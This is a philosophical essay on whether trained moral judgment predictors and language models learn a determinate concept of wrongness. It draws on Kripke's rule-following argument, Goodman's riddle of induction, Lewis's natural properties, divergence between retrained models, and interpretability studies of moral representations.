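- Is the function the extension of a moral concept? The extension of a concept is everything it applies to, so the predictor would have to answer "wrong" for exactly the acts that are wrong according to the concept. The dispute about divergence concerns this question.

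Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A pipeline could return the same function on every run and be wrong every time, as a skin-cancer network that relies on surgical ink might be. Another pipeline could return many functions, one of which matches the concept. A definite function can also be the wrong one. A calculator with a damaged chip computes a definite function, and we call it faulty because we know what its makers built it to do.

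Kripke's sceptic raises a similar problem about people by asking what fact makes it true that someone meant plus and not quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) distinguishes two conditions that an answer might have to meet. The extensionality condition requires a fact that singles out the right answers, such as 125 for 68 + 57. The normativity condition requires that the fact also account for what the person ought to answer, or is justified in answering. Most philosophers accept the extensionality condition, but they disagree about the normativity condition. If both conditions apply, a predictor could return the right verdict in every case and still lack the concept.

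### Telling a mistake from a different concept

A defender of a diverging predictor can say that it has the concept but made a mistake. Someone who forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57 still means addition by "plus".

Explaining why this is a mistake is harder than it looks. Kripke objects to one natural explanation, that what people mean by a word depends on how they are disposed to use it, because meaning determines what people should answer and dispositions determine only what they will answer. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates the problem with someone who calls horses "horse" but, on dark nights, also says "horse" of cows that look like horses. If the word means whatever this person applies it to, it means "horse or cow", so the answers on dark nights are correct and no answer could ever be a mistake.

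If a predictor's concept covers whatever it labels "wrong", the predictor can never misapply that concept. A predictor that condemns harmless rule-breaking would be applying its own concept correctly, and so would Delphi in its answer to "mass genocide for greater good". Two predictors that diverge would then have different concepts, and neither would be mistaken.

Boghossian considers a repair that lets only some dispositions fix the meaning. The principle that selects them must pick out exactly the dispositions to use the word correctly, without mentioning meaning or correctness, since it is supposed to explain both. For a network, one might select the verdicts it gives with high confidence, or those that stay the same when the input is reworded.

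Jared Warren made a proposal of this kind for people in 2020. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with her thinking. Wrong answers she gives when tired can then count as mistakes. Similarly, a predictor's verdict could count as a mistake if it flips when someone changes the weather in a story.

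Systematic errors are more difficult. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. She may be sober, rested and consistent. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but her dispositions fit an operation for which 28 is the right answer. Critics of Warren's proposal argue that it can rule out such alternatives only by assuming, in its description of normal situations, that the person means addition. A predictor that confidently condemns every harmless violation raises the same problem. Testing it on many reworded scenarios can rule out occasional errors, but not the possibility that it has the ordinary concept and always misapplies it to this kind of case.

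Defenders might also say that the predictor would have given the right verdict in better conditions. Boghossian points out that a tortoise would overtake a hare if the tortoise were much bigger and faster, but this does not show that tortoises can overtake hares. In later work, which the encyclopedia summarises, he compares a glass on a distant planet with a person adding enormous numbers. The glass would break there without any change in its physical makeup, but the person would need a different brain to add the numbers.

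This distinction is easy to apply to networks, because further training changes the weights and clarifying a story does not. The claim that the predictor would have condemned the broken promise if the story had said that the promise was solemn is therefore about the existing predictor, whereas the claim that it would have done so after more training is about a different one.

The pattern of a model's failures can also help show whether it has learned a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that success on a finite set of tests, even tests on unfamiliar cases, does not establish that a model has acquired a rule. But they expect a model that has learned addition either to cope with longer numbers or to get worse gradually, as limits on memory and precision take effect. In their addition experiment, the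 models were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond those lengths. The paper examines six ways of improving performance on longer numbers, and many helped, but none removed the collapse.

In moral cases, an overloaded predictor should fail more often as stories get longer and involve more people, whereas one with a different rule about promises should fail even on one short sentence about a promise to someone who has died. This comparison separates overload from a systematic difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference is an error like Smith's or a different concept.

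A person's response to correction often helps to show whether she had learned a determinate concept. If someone shows Smith how to carry in addition and she says that she has been doing it wrong, she is applying a standard that she already accepted. Kripke's own answer to the sceptic relies on a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that speakers take part in such a practice, whereas a model being tested is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments. A classifier with fixed weights cannot accept a correction, and retraining it would produce a different function. A language model can respond to corrections in conversation, so researchers could offer it both good and bad corrections. If it accepted both, its agreement would not be evidence that it had recognised a mistake.

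A mistake is usually the better explanation for an isolated odd verdict. That explanation becomes less convincing as the odd verdicts become more confident, more consistent and easier to predict from a different rule.

### Disagreement among people

Two people who argue about whether capital punishment is wrong normally share the concept of wrongness, since otherwise they would be talking about different things. Their disagreement is consistent with the argument from divergence, which concludes that at least one of them lacks the concept or misapplies it. Each of them already thinks the other misapplies it. Human disagreement undermines only the further inference that divergence shows a lack of the concept.

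People who disagree about capital punishment still agree on many clear cases and recognise each other's reasons as relevant. They often disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts, such as whether executions deter murder, or different experiences and interests. Two predictors that differ only in their random seeds have the same training data and no interests, so most of these explanations do not apply to them.

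Two predictors may also diverge because short scenarios leave out circumstances, and each predictor may respond as if different ones held. For example, one might classify breaking a promise to a dead man as wrong because relatives in such stories usually care about his wishes. Researchers could test this by adding that he had no relatives and that nobody else knew of the promise. If the predictors then gave the same verdict, they had diverged because they responded as if different facts held. If they still gave opposite verdicts with high confidence, they probably classify promise-breaking differently.

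Even if two networks diverge only because of their random seeds, that would not show that either lacks moral concepts. People's moral views depend partly on accidents of upbringing, and someone who would have thought differently with other parents can still have good reasons for their views. Likewise, the seed may lead one network to respond to harm and another to rule-breaking, both of which people treat as morally relevant. The case against a predictor is stronger if the seed made it respond to something morally irrelevant, such as the word "save".

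People's moral concepts may also leave some disputes open. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that there is often no single correct answer when reasonable people can disagree. It surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and finds that 52 compared the models' verdicts with reference answers, while ten assessed whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range.

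If they are right about a whole class of disputes, people's concept of wrongness is indeterminate for those disputes. Premise 3 then does not apply, because correct use of the concept does not require any one verdict. A predictor trained on people's judgments could hardly have learned a determinate concept from them, and its divergence from other predictors would not be a failing. However, this reply covers only cases that reasonable people dispute, so it does not excuse a predictor that labels genocide acceptable.

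### Borderline cases

Some disputed cases may be borderline. Suppose someone promises to arrive at noon. Arriving one minute late hardly breaks the promise, and arriving three hours late clearly does. For some arrival times in between, the concept of breaking a promise doesn't determine whether the promise was broken. The format requires a yes or a no, so each predictor has to draw a sharper line than the concept does. If one predictor switches to "wrong" at 15 minutes and another at 20, they diverge about someone who is 17 minutes late, although both may have the concept.

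This reply has limits that researchers can estimate. Let B be the set of borderline cases. If two predictors both apply the same otherwise determinate concept correctly, they can diverge only on cases in B, so

P(f ≠ g) ≤ P(B).

Suppose two predictors diverge on 25% of the cases in a stress test, and at most 10% of the cases are borderline. Then at least 15% of the cases are clear ones that one of the predictors gets wrong.

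P(B) is hard to estimate without relying on the predictors' own disagreements. A divided vote is an imperfect sign of B, because people who consistently follow different rules can disagree without anyone hesitating. Better signs are that individuals hesitate or change their answers when asked again, and that the case lies between two clear ones on a scale, as 17 minutes lies between one minute and three hours.

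The predictors' confidence is less useful, because in the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, it was only somewhat lower for disputed stories than for clear ones.

The promise to the dead man does not look borderline in this way. The story can make it certain that someone made the promise and broke it, and that nobody lost anything. Crossing an empty street at a red light also plainly breaks a rule and harms nobody. The dispute is over whether harm or rule-breaking matters. A concept that gave no answer for either kind of act would be indeterminate, because it would leave open far more than its borderline cases.

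### Predicting judgments without having the concept

Another reply is that a moral judgment predictor does not need moral concepts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) use an analogy with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would not be good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They say that Delphi similarly models common moral intuitions but lacks the deeper competence that ethical reasoning requires.

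If they are right, the two verdicts about the dead man's promise are forecasts of what people would say. Researchers can check them by asking people, and if most people give the same answer, one of the forecasts is wrong. That error would show that a predictor had failed to learn how people judge such promises, but not that it had misapplied a moral concept. Learning the concept behind people's judgments may be the best way to forecast them in unfamiliar cases, but high accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show that a predictor has learned it.

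In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Whether predictors diverge is poor evidence of whether they are competent. Two competent judges can weigh the same considerations differently and reach opposite verdicts, while two incompetent predictors can agree because they rely on the same irrelevant words.

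Kilov and colleagues therefore tested reasoning more directly. In their first experiment, six language models and people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 published scenarios. Other participants compared pairs of answers on five abilities, including identifying the relevant features and noticing missing information. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any ability, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario.

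The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the group that ran the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on this ability, compared with 0.14 in the first experiment. Those scores mean that participants would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% and 53% of the time, respectively. The published scenarios had apparently made the task easier for the models by presenting only what mattered. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

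MINT Lab also describes a test by Nunes and colleagues (2024) of whether models apply the values they endorse. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, endorsements of abstract values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in judgments on concrete scenarios, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People are not very consistent by this measure either, but the gap suggests that these older models' concrete judgments were only weakly related to the abstract values they endorsed.

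Newer evidence is more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that several pessimistic papers overstated their findings. It compared the considerations that people and frontier models listed for assessing moral analyses of the same cases. The models' lists covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human lists and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant ones. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a case, but it does not show that their verdicts depend on those considerations or weigh them appropriately.

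Researchers also disagree about how to measure competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) criticizes existing tests for using human answers as the standard when people's values differ, and proposes testing structural conditions instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes disagreement over whether the term "moral competence" applies to language models at all.

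### How a realist and an anti-realist would read the divergence

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If there is such a fact about the dead man's promise, one of the two verdicts is true and the other is false. This holds even though both predictors fit people's labels equally well, because labels are only fallible evidence of what is wrong. A realist can therefore say that one predictor better forecasts people's verdicts while the other better identifies wrong acts.

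The realist still has to explain how the output "wrong" comes to stand for real wrongness when the training cases fit several properties. The closest thing to an answer in the literature on Kripke is David Lewis's 1983 argument that some properties group things that are genuinely alike, and that these natural properties are better candidates for what people mean. Adding is a better candidate than quadding because it treats small and large numbers alike.

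Naturalness would count against a moral rule that changed on Tuesdays. It helps less with the two promise rules, because each groups acts that are alike in some respect, either as broken promises or as acts that leave someone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a general objection to Lewis's view, that people usually know what they mean without inferring it from facts about naturalness.

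Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the realist's kind, and they interpret the divergence in several ways. For a non-factualist such as A. J. Ayer, "breaking that promise was wrong" expresses disapproval and states no fact. The two verdicts then conflict as approval and disapproval do, and neither is true. The non-factualist can still criticize a predictor for misrepresenting the attitudes of the people whose judgments it is supposed to predict. An error theorist such as J. L. Mackie thinks that moral judgments are attempts to state facts that do not exist. On this view, the concept of wrongness could be fully determinate and still apply to nothing. The predictor's verdict that the man acted wrongly would then be false, as would the human judgments of wrongness in its training data.

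Pock and colleagues treat values as social objects that people continually renegotiate, and think that no value has a single, unified content. They claim that language models trained on enough representative text already grasp morality "in concept", because the text contains the many conflicting ways in which people use moral terms. If a model like Delphi answers that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, they suggest that the answer might reflect a system of moral meaning that exists in society. On their view, saying that a model had not learned one determinate moral concept would not be a criticism of it.

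This interpretation risks the same problem as "horse or cow". If every strange verdict reflects a real system of meaning, no verdict is a mistake. Researchers could limit the risk by looking for people who would defend the verdict. Some people do put loyalty to friends above honesty towards strangers, but it is much harder to find a community whose morality explains Delphi's answer about genocide. When two networks learn from the same text and differ only in their seeds, society's conflicting values may explain why both rules were available, but not why each network learned the rule it did.

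George Wilson, in his response to Kripke, holds that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". If so, neither predictor has departed from the concept of wrongness until people have considered promises to the dead, and later practice could make either verdict correct.

None of these forms of moral anti-realism depends on Kripke's sceptical conclusion that there are no facts about what anyone means by any word. That conclusion would apply to "horse" and "plus" as much as to "wrong", so it gives no special reason to doubt that a predictor has learned a moral concept.

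Boghossian also argues that denying all facts about meaning leads to a contradiction. Anyone who says that a class of meaningful statements is neither true nor false must treat truth as a genuine property, and whether a statement has a genuine property is a matter of fact. But whether a statement is true depends on what it means, so without facts about meaning there would be no facts about truth, and truth could not be a genuine property. Denying that there are facts about goodness does not lead to this contradiction, because it leaves the facts about meaning in place. A person can therefore reject all moral facts and still hold that there is a fact about which concept, if any, a predictor has learned.

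## Whether agreement among predictors would show that one was learned

If a researcher retrained a moral judgment predictor 25 times and all 25 versions gave the same verdict on each of 1,000 scenarios, including unfamiliar ones, their agreement would not show that they had learned a determinate moral concept. They could all be wrong in the same way, and infinitely many rules would match the 1,000 verdicts.

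Predictors can share an error because they share training data. If every training story about breaking into a building involved a burglar, all 25 might condemn a firefighter who breaks in to save someone. Let c be the chance that something common to all the predictors leads them all to the wrong verdict on a case, and let r be the chance that a predictor otherwise goes wrong independently of the rest. The chance that M predictors are all wrong is

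c + (1 − c)r^M.

If r is 10% and c is zero, three predictors would all be wrong on 0.1% of cases. If c rises to 5%, three would all be wrong on 5.1% of cases, and 25 on 5.0%. Wittgenstein compared this kind of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm its story. Reward models in an ensemble shared errors in this way, as did the top three language models in Machidon and colleagues' study.

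The problem of matching rules would remain even if every verdict were right. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double, 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 in turn, and 7004 under a cubic formula they give. That formula is one of an infinite family:

f(n) = n² − n + 2 + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3).

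The last term is zero for the first three numbers, so every value of k gives 2, 4, 8. The fourth number is 14 + 6k, and Ghojogh and Ghojogh's formula has k = 1165. The same construction works for moral verdicts. If a rule matches the 1,000 verdicts, reversing its verdict on a scenario that nobody has tried produces another rule that matches them. The other 24 predictors don't help exclude this new rule, because their verdicts on the 1,000 scenarios are identical.

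Testing more scenarios gives a better estimate of how often the predictors diverge. If they never diverge on n scenarios drawn at random from one source, their rate of divergence for that source is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 scenarios. This limit does not apply to how often the predictors are wrong.

### Empirical and sceptical underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it fits other conclusions equally well. Underspecification is an empirical form of this, in which a real training pipeline can return predictors that follow different rules but fit the data equally well. Researchers can measure it by retraining, and its degree varies, since two predictors may disagree on 2% of new cases or on 25%. More data can reduce it. For example, one label for a broken promise to a dead man can rule out one of the two promise rules.

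Kripke's sceptic relies on a broader kind of underdetermination, in which every conceivable rule that fits the labels counts as a candidate. This includes rules that no pipeline is likely to return, such as one that condemns broken promises until the year 2100 and permits them afterwards. Because there is no limit to the scenarios people could describe, infinitely many rules always remain, even though new labels exclude some. By contrast, if only 1,020 scenarios were possible and people had labelled 1,000 of them, the other 20 could receive verdicts in about a million ways, and each new label would halve that number.

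A finite record fits many rules as a matter of mathematics, whether or not trained predictors diverge, so divergence among them is not evidence for the sceptic's view. Calculators from the same factory agree on every sum anyone has tried, but the sceptic can still ask what makes it true that they add. Conversely, the existence of contrived rules does not show how often a training pipeline will return one.

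Barman and colleagues also distinguish Kripke's challenge from general doubts about induction, which concern how we can know what will happen in cases we haven't observed. We can find out what a trained network with fixed weights does in a new case by running it. But running it doesn't establish what makes one output the correct one, which is Kripke's question.

Still, each kind of underdetermination adds something to the other. Harm and rule-breaking are harder to dismiss than quus, because people do treat both as reasons for condemning an act, whereas nobody has ever meant quus by "plus". If retrained predictors divided between the two, both would be serious candidates for the learned rule, and a defender could not answer the sceptic by saying that the training procedure selects one of them. The sceptical argument shows that even if all 25 predictors agree, something else must make their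 verdict correct, such as a moral fact or a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues note that a practice that settles which answer is correct still does not explain what ability produces the answer.

Experiments by Barman and colleagues show how little correct answers can reveal about a model. Two models from the Qwen family had almost the same accuracy on 214 school mathematics problems, 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller. Each model then had to write a general formula for a similar problem and apply its own formula to new quantities. Accuracy was 86.9% for the larger model and 72.0% for the smaller. In another test, the larger model was given an explicit procedure for adding numbers digit by digit. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but wrote out every step correctly for only 24 of them. The model may not have reached its answers through the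 steps it wrote, but the 90 correct sums don't show that it followed the procedure.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right rule

One reply to the sceptic is that the competing rules are not equally likely to be learned. Training tends to produce simple functions, and a rule with an arbitrary exception for untried scenarios is more complicated than the same rule without the exception.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem for this reply in 1955. He called something "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two lead to different predictions after the date. Goodman called predicates that we extend to new cases, like "green", projectible. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that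 he was asking why we treat only one of two equally well-supported generalisations as a legitimate conjecture, not how we can be sure about the future.

According to *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019), learning theory uses Occam's razor to choose among explanations that fit the evidence, preferring the simplest. In one formal version, a rule's complexity K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and each rule starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−K). If the date in "grue" adds 20 bits to the program, the weight falls by a factor of about a million.

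Goodman's objection is that simplicity depends on the language. Suppose "bleen" means blue before the date and green afterwards. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" means grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so "green" is the predicate whose definition needs a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) says that complexity theory does not solve the riddle, but suggests looking at how the size of a hypothesis grows with the size of the learning problem. Translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates.

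That is reassuring only in the long run. *Law without law* (2017) proves that a regularity that has held for long enough will probably continue, then points out that the theorem also applies to a rule that reverses after some enormous number of observations. These do not conflict, because the theorem does not specify how long is long enough. A moral judgment predictor is trained on a finite number of labels, so such a guarantee does not rule out a contrived rule.

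Even with an agreed language, the simplest rule may be wrong. "Killing is wrong" is simpler than "killing is wrong except in self-defence", and if no labelled story involves self-defence, choosing the simpler rule leaves out the exception. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* gives the example of a hiring model trained on twenty years of records from a workplace biased against women. A simple pattern in those records may include the bias.

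What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple for people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with image-recognition networks that small changes to a picture can fool. These networks rely partly on features that people cannot make sense of, which raises the question of whether sensitivity to such features explains why networks do so well at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. If it does, we have no special reason to think that the features people find natural are the projectible ones. Researchers can check whether an unfamiliar feature is reliable for proteins by measuring the folded shape, but they have no comparable way to measure wrongness. An unfamiliar feature that predicted every human verdict so far might be an accident of the labels or something morally relevant that people had overlooked, and accuracy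 on those labels would not show which.

When McCoy and colleagues retrained a model, some runs used a shortcut and others used sentence structure, so a preference for simple functions did not determine which one a run learned. Teney and colleagues' collages contained four equally useful features, and models given ordinary training relied on the handwritten digit because it was the easiest to learn. Predictors can therefore agree because one feature is easy for a network to learn, whether or not people would use it.

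### Natural properties

David Lewis's idea of natural properties is that the world, rather than the learner, makes some properties privileged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what our thoughts and words refer to. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example that having a negative charge is far more natural than the property of either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

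This idea would supply a standard for mistakes. Someone who sometimes calls cows "horse" in the dark still means horse, and is mistaken about the cows, because being a horse is a more natural property than being either a horse or a cow on a dark night. Likewise, if the output "wrong" referred to the most natural property that roughly fits a predictor's verdicts, some of those verdicts could be errors. All 25 agreeing predictors could be mistaken about a case, and two diverging predictors could refer to the same property, with one of them misapplying it. On this view, agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for having learned the right concept.

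The formula behind this reasoning, that meaning is use plus naturalness, simplifies Lewis's position. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the formula is at best a fallible heuristic. Naturalness is itself disputed. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers have adopted the notion enthusiastically, while others think it has made metaphysics worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a sceptical view on which naturalness is a projection of human concerns onto the world. Some philosophers keep the idea of eligibility without tying it to the world's structure, and *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* discusses one such alternative, "parochial eligibility". If the standard for eligibility is a human one, it matters again whether a network groups cases as people do.

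It is unclear whether moral properties are natural in Lewis's sense. His best examples come from physics, and lying, theft and neglect have little in common physically. If wrongness is natural, it must be natural at some higher level, perhaps as being alive is. Some realists think it is, because that would explain a puzzle that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons call Moral Twin Earth. In the puzzle, two communities both use "wrong" to guide conduct, but one applies it mainly according to an act's consequences and the other mainly according to duties. They seem to disagree, not just to use one word for two properties. If one highly natural moral property existed, both communities could be referring to it.

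The apparent disagreement can be explained without this assumption. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams, 2018) derives the stable reference of "wrong" from assumptions about what people ought to do and from radical interpretation, a theory on which people's thoughts have the contents that make the best sense of those people. This explanation is harder to extend to a moral judgment predictor. Both communities on Moral Twin Earth avoid what they call wrong and blame people for it. A classifier that only outputs labels does neither, so an interpreter would have much less evidence of what its labels mean.

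Even if we knew what each predictor's "wrong" referred to, we would still have to decide which predictor to consult when acting. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is wrong in both our sense and the other community's sense, but still has to decide which sense to consult when acting. If one predictor's "wrong" referred to harm and another's to rule-breaking, someone who knew this would face the same choice.

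### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also examine how a network produces its judgments. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested whether language models have components specific to moral judgment. They used pairs of short phrases that differ by at most a few words, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". They used five annotators' ratings to select 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms (prudence, manners, taste or evidence) and 40 descriptive pairs that don't concern anyone's conduct. They then had 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "[phrase] is morally", and measured how much more each model favoured words like "acceptable" for the better phrase in a pair.

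They focused on attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier words. To measure a head's effect, they ran a model on the worse version of a pair, replaced that head's output with its output for the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. Tests on a separate set of moral pairs had already identified ten heads in each model that seemed specific to morality. On the new pairs, when the sentence included the word "morally", these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for other norms (ratio 1.00, 97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

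These heads also affect the models' scores on text other than the researchers' own phrases. In a sample of 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them eliminated 37–39% of the difference between the scores for acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while removing ten randomly chosen heads eliminated 1–3%.

Liga and colleagues also found a direction, a fixed list of numbers, that shifts verdicts when added to a model's internal state. They computed it from non-moral norms, but in all 14 models it raised the evaluation of moral, normative and descriptive phrases.

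The evidence suggests that the models have more than a general concept of good and bad. When the sentence ended "is a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen for 81–92% of the phrases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Removing a direction that carries this information weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested, and affected the other pairs less or not at all. The models were also tested on 23 pairs of cases such as "driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and the same phrase with "your own seatbelt". The preference was stronger when others bore the harm in 11 of 28 combinations of model and sentence form, and weaker in none. A network can use the same components for several concepts. People may do something similar, and psychologists still dispute whether moral judgment is a separate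 capacity.

The shared components also don't determine which acts a model condemns. All 14 models had the same general organisation, but some separated acceptable from unacceptable ETHICS scenarios better than others. A typical model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one about 90% of the time, and the worst model did so 73% of the time. The findings are limited by the phrases, which are short and in English. The ten heads account for only a fifth to a quarter of the preference on these phrases, and when the models had to choose between two options, the heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

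*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for distinctions within morality. For each of five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), it takes the model's average internal state on scenarios about that concern and subtracts the average on contrasting scenarios. It then steers the model along the resulting direction to test whether its moral behaviour changes. A model could have a direction for each concern and still use shared machinery for evaluation, because a network can represent which concern is at stake separately from whether the act is good or bad. Steering is an important check because a difference between averages may come from vocabulary alone. Many of the features that Liga and colleagues first identified as moral responded mainly to the word "morally". They were 70–99% as active for descriptive phrases such as "the harvest after a season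 of steady rain is morally" as for moral ones.

A common way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal state as input. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied probes to 37 stages in the early training of an open model with one billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed level through step 36,000, the last stage tested.

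Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured how much random noise was needed to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. Needing less noise means the representation is more fragile. The average amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy had levelled off, but most of this drop came from a change in the size of the network's internal numbers. After rescaling to correct for this, the amount was nearly constant, at 13.8 and 15.0.

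A comparison of three training texts is more convincing. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the same early version of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writings by Darwin. The best probe accuracy was 74% or 75% each time. With scale controlled, however, the model trained on repeated statements tolerated noise of only 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The seed might account for some of this gap, because the interval for the difference from the model trained on stories barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91), and Reblitz-Richardson leaves repeating the experiment with several seeds to later work.

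If the result holds, it resembles underspecification inside the network, because probes can be equally accurate even when the network's representations of a distinction differ in robustness. Similarly, predictors that agree on every case tried might differ in how easily a small disturbance would change their verdicts. But measuring fragility wouldn't show which concept a predictor had learned, because a network could represent the wrong distinction very robustly.

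Evidence of this kind can help decide between two serious candidates. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that tracks harm and removes it while the network judges stories that separate harm from rule-breaking. If the verdicts on harmful but permitted acts change from "wrong" to "okay" and the verdicts on harmless violations stay the same, the network's verdicts on the harmful acts depend on harm. This would be better evidence than the verdicts alone, particularly if the test gave the same result in every retrained predictor.

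Examining the network's internals would not answer the sceptic. The researcher calls a direction in the network "harm" because it matched harm in a finite set of examples, but the direction would also have matched those examples if it represented only harm before the year 2100. A probe has the same weakness, since it is a classifier trained on a limited set of labels. Even a complete account of the mechanism would explain why the network outputs "wrong" without showing that the verdict is correct.

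### Learning moral concepts from language at large

The competing rules discussed so far are ones that fit labelled verdicts. But a predictor built on a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, and its moral concepts may come from that text. Similarly, children learn what "unfair" means by hearing the word in complaints, excuses, stories and arguments, not from a table of labelled cases.

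Pock and colleagues argue that the content of a value such as fairness consists of its connections with other things, including impartiality and the idea that effort deserves reward. People express these connections in language, so a model trained on enough representative text can learn them without any labelled verdicts. On this view, later training on chosen verdicts only removes some of the moral outlooks the model has already learned, leaving those of the people who chose the verdicts.

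Some evidence supports part of this. Delphi needed very few labelled examples to reach most of its accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson's study is a more direct test, because its main model had trained only on text, without a set of labelled moral verdicts. Some of the study's sentence pairs differ in a mild word whose moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Others differ in who receives something or what follows from an act. A probe trained on three types of pair and tested on a fourth was right 84.8% of the time at the end of the model's training, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that used only the words. The model's internal state therefore carried information about how the words combine. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, this does not show that the model represents moral concepts in any deeper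 sense, such as one that extends to moral situations unlike those in its training text.

Ordinary text also covers cases that labelled datasets omit. The Norm Bank may contain no promises to dead friends, for example, but novels, wills and works of philosophy contain many. Learning from language could therefore reduce empirical underdetermination considerably.

Pock and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on a model faithfully representing the society it learns from, and they note that its training text may largely omit the moral outlooks of cultures with strong oral traditions. Even a perfect record would include people who think a promise to the dead is still binding and people who think it is not. Learning from that record would give a model information about the dispute, but not a determinate concept that settles it. Pock and colleagues accept this, since they think no value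 has a single content. Yet a moral judgment predictor has to output a verdict, and the wording of the question, the labels used in fine-tuning or the random seed may determine which one it gives.

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models diverged more when their pretraining seeds differed, which is evidence that general text does not determine how a network generalizes from what people teach it. Those networks were small and each trained on only part of the corpus, so today's largest models might diverge less. Repeating the experiment with moral verdicts would be a fair test of the argument from language.

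A different objection is that learning patterns of use is not enough, however complete the text. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce sequences that match addition without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also traces the norms of language to its social function, and holds that interaction brings people's understanding of language closer together. A corpus contains many examples of people correcting one another, but a model that learns from them has not itself been held to a standard.

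The objection is weaker against a language model, which people can correct in conversation, than against a classifier with fixed weights. It also can't rest on the finite record alone, because a person's past use of "wrong" is finite too. Pock and colleagues say that meaning is always underdetermined, for people as well as for models, and that communication works anyway. If participation in a practice is what matters, there would be a better test than comparing 25 copies of a predictor with one another. Researchers could correct one copy on a few cases, give it the reasons, and see whether it then judges new cases of the same kind as people do.
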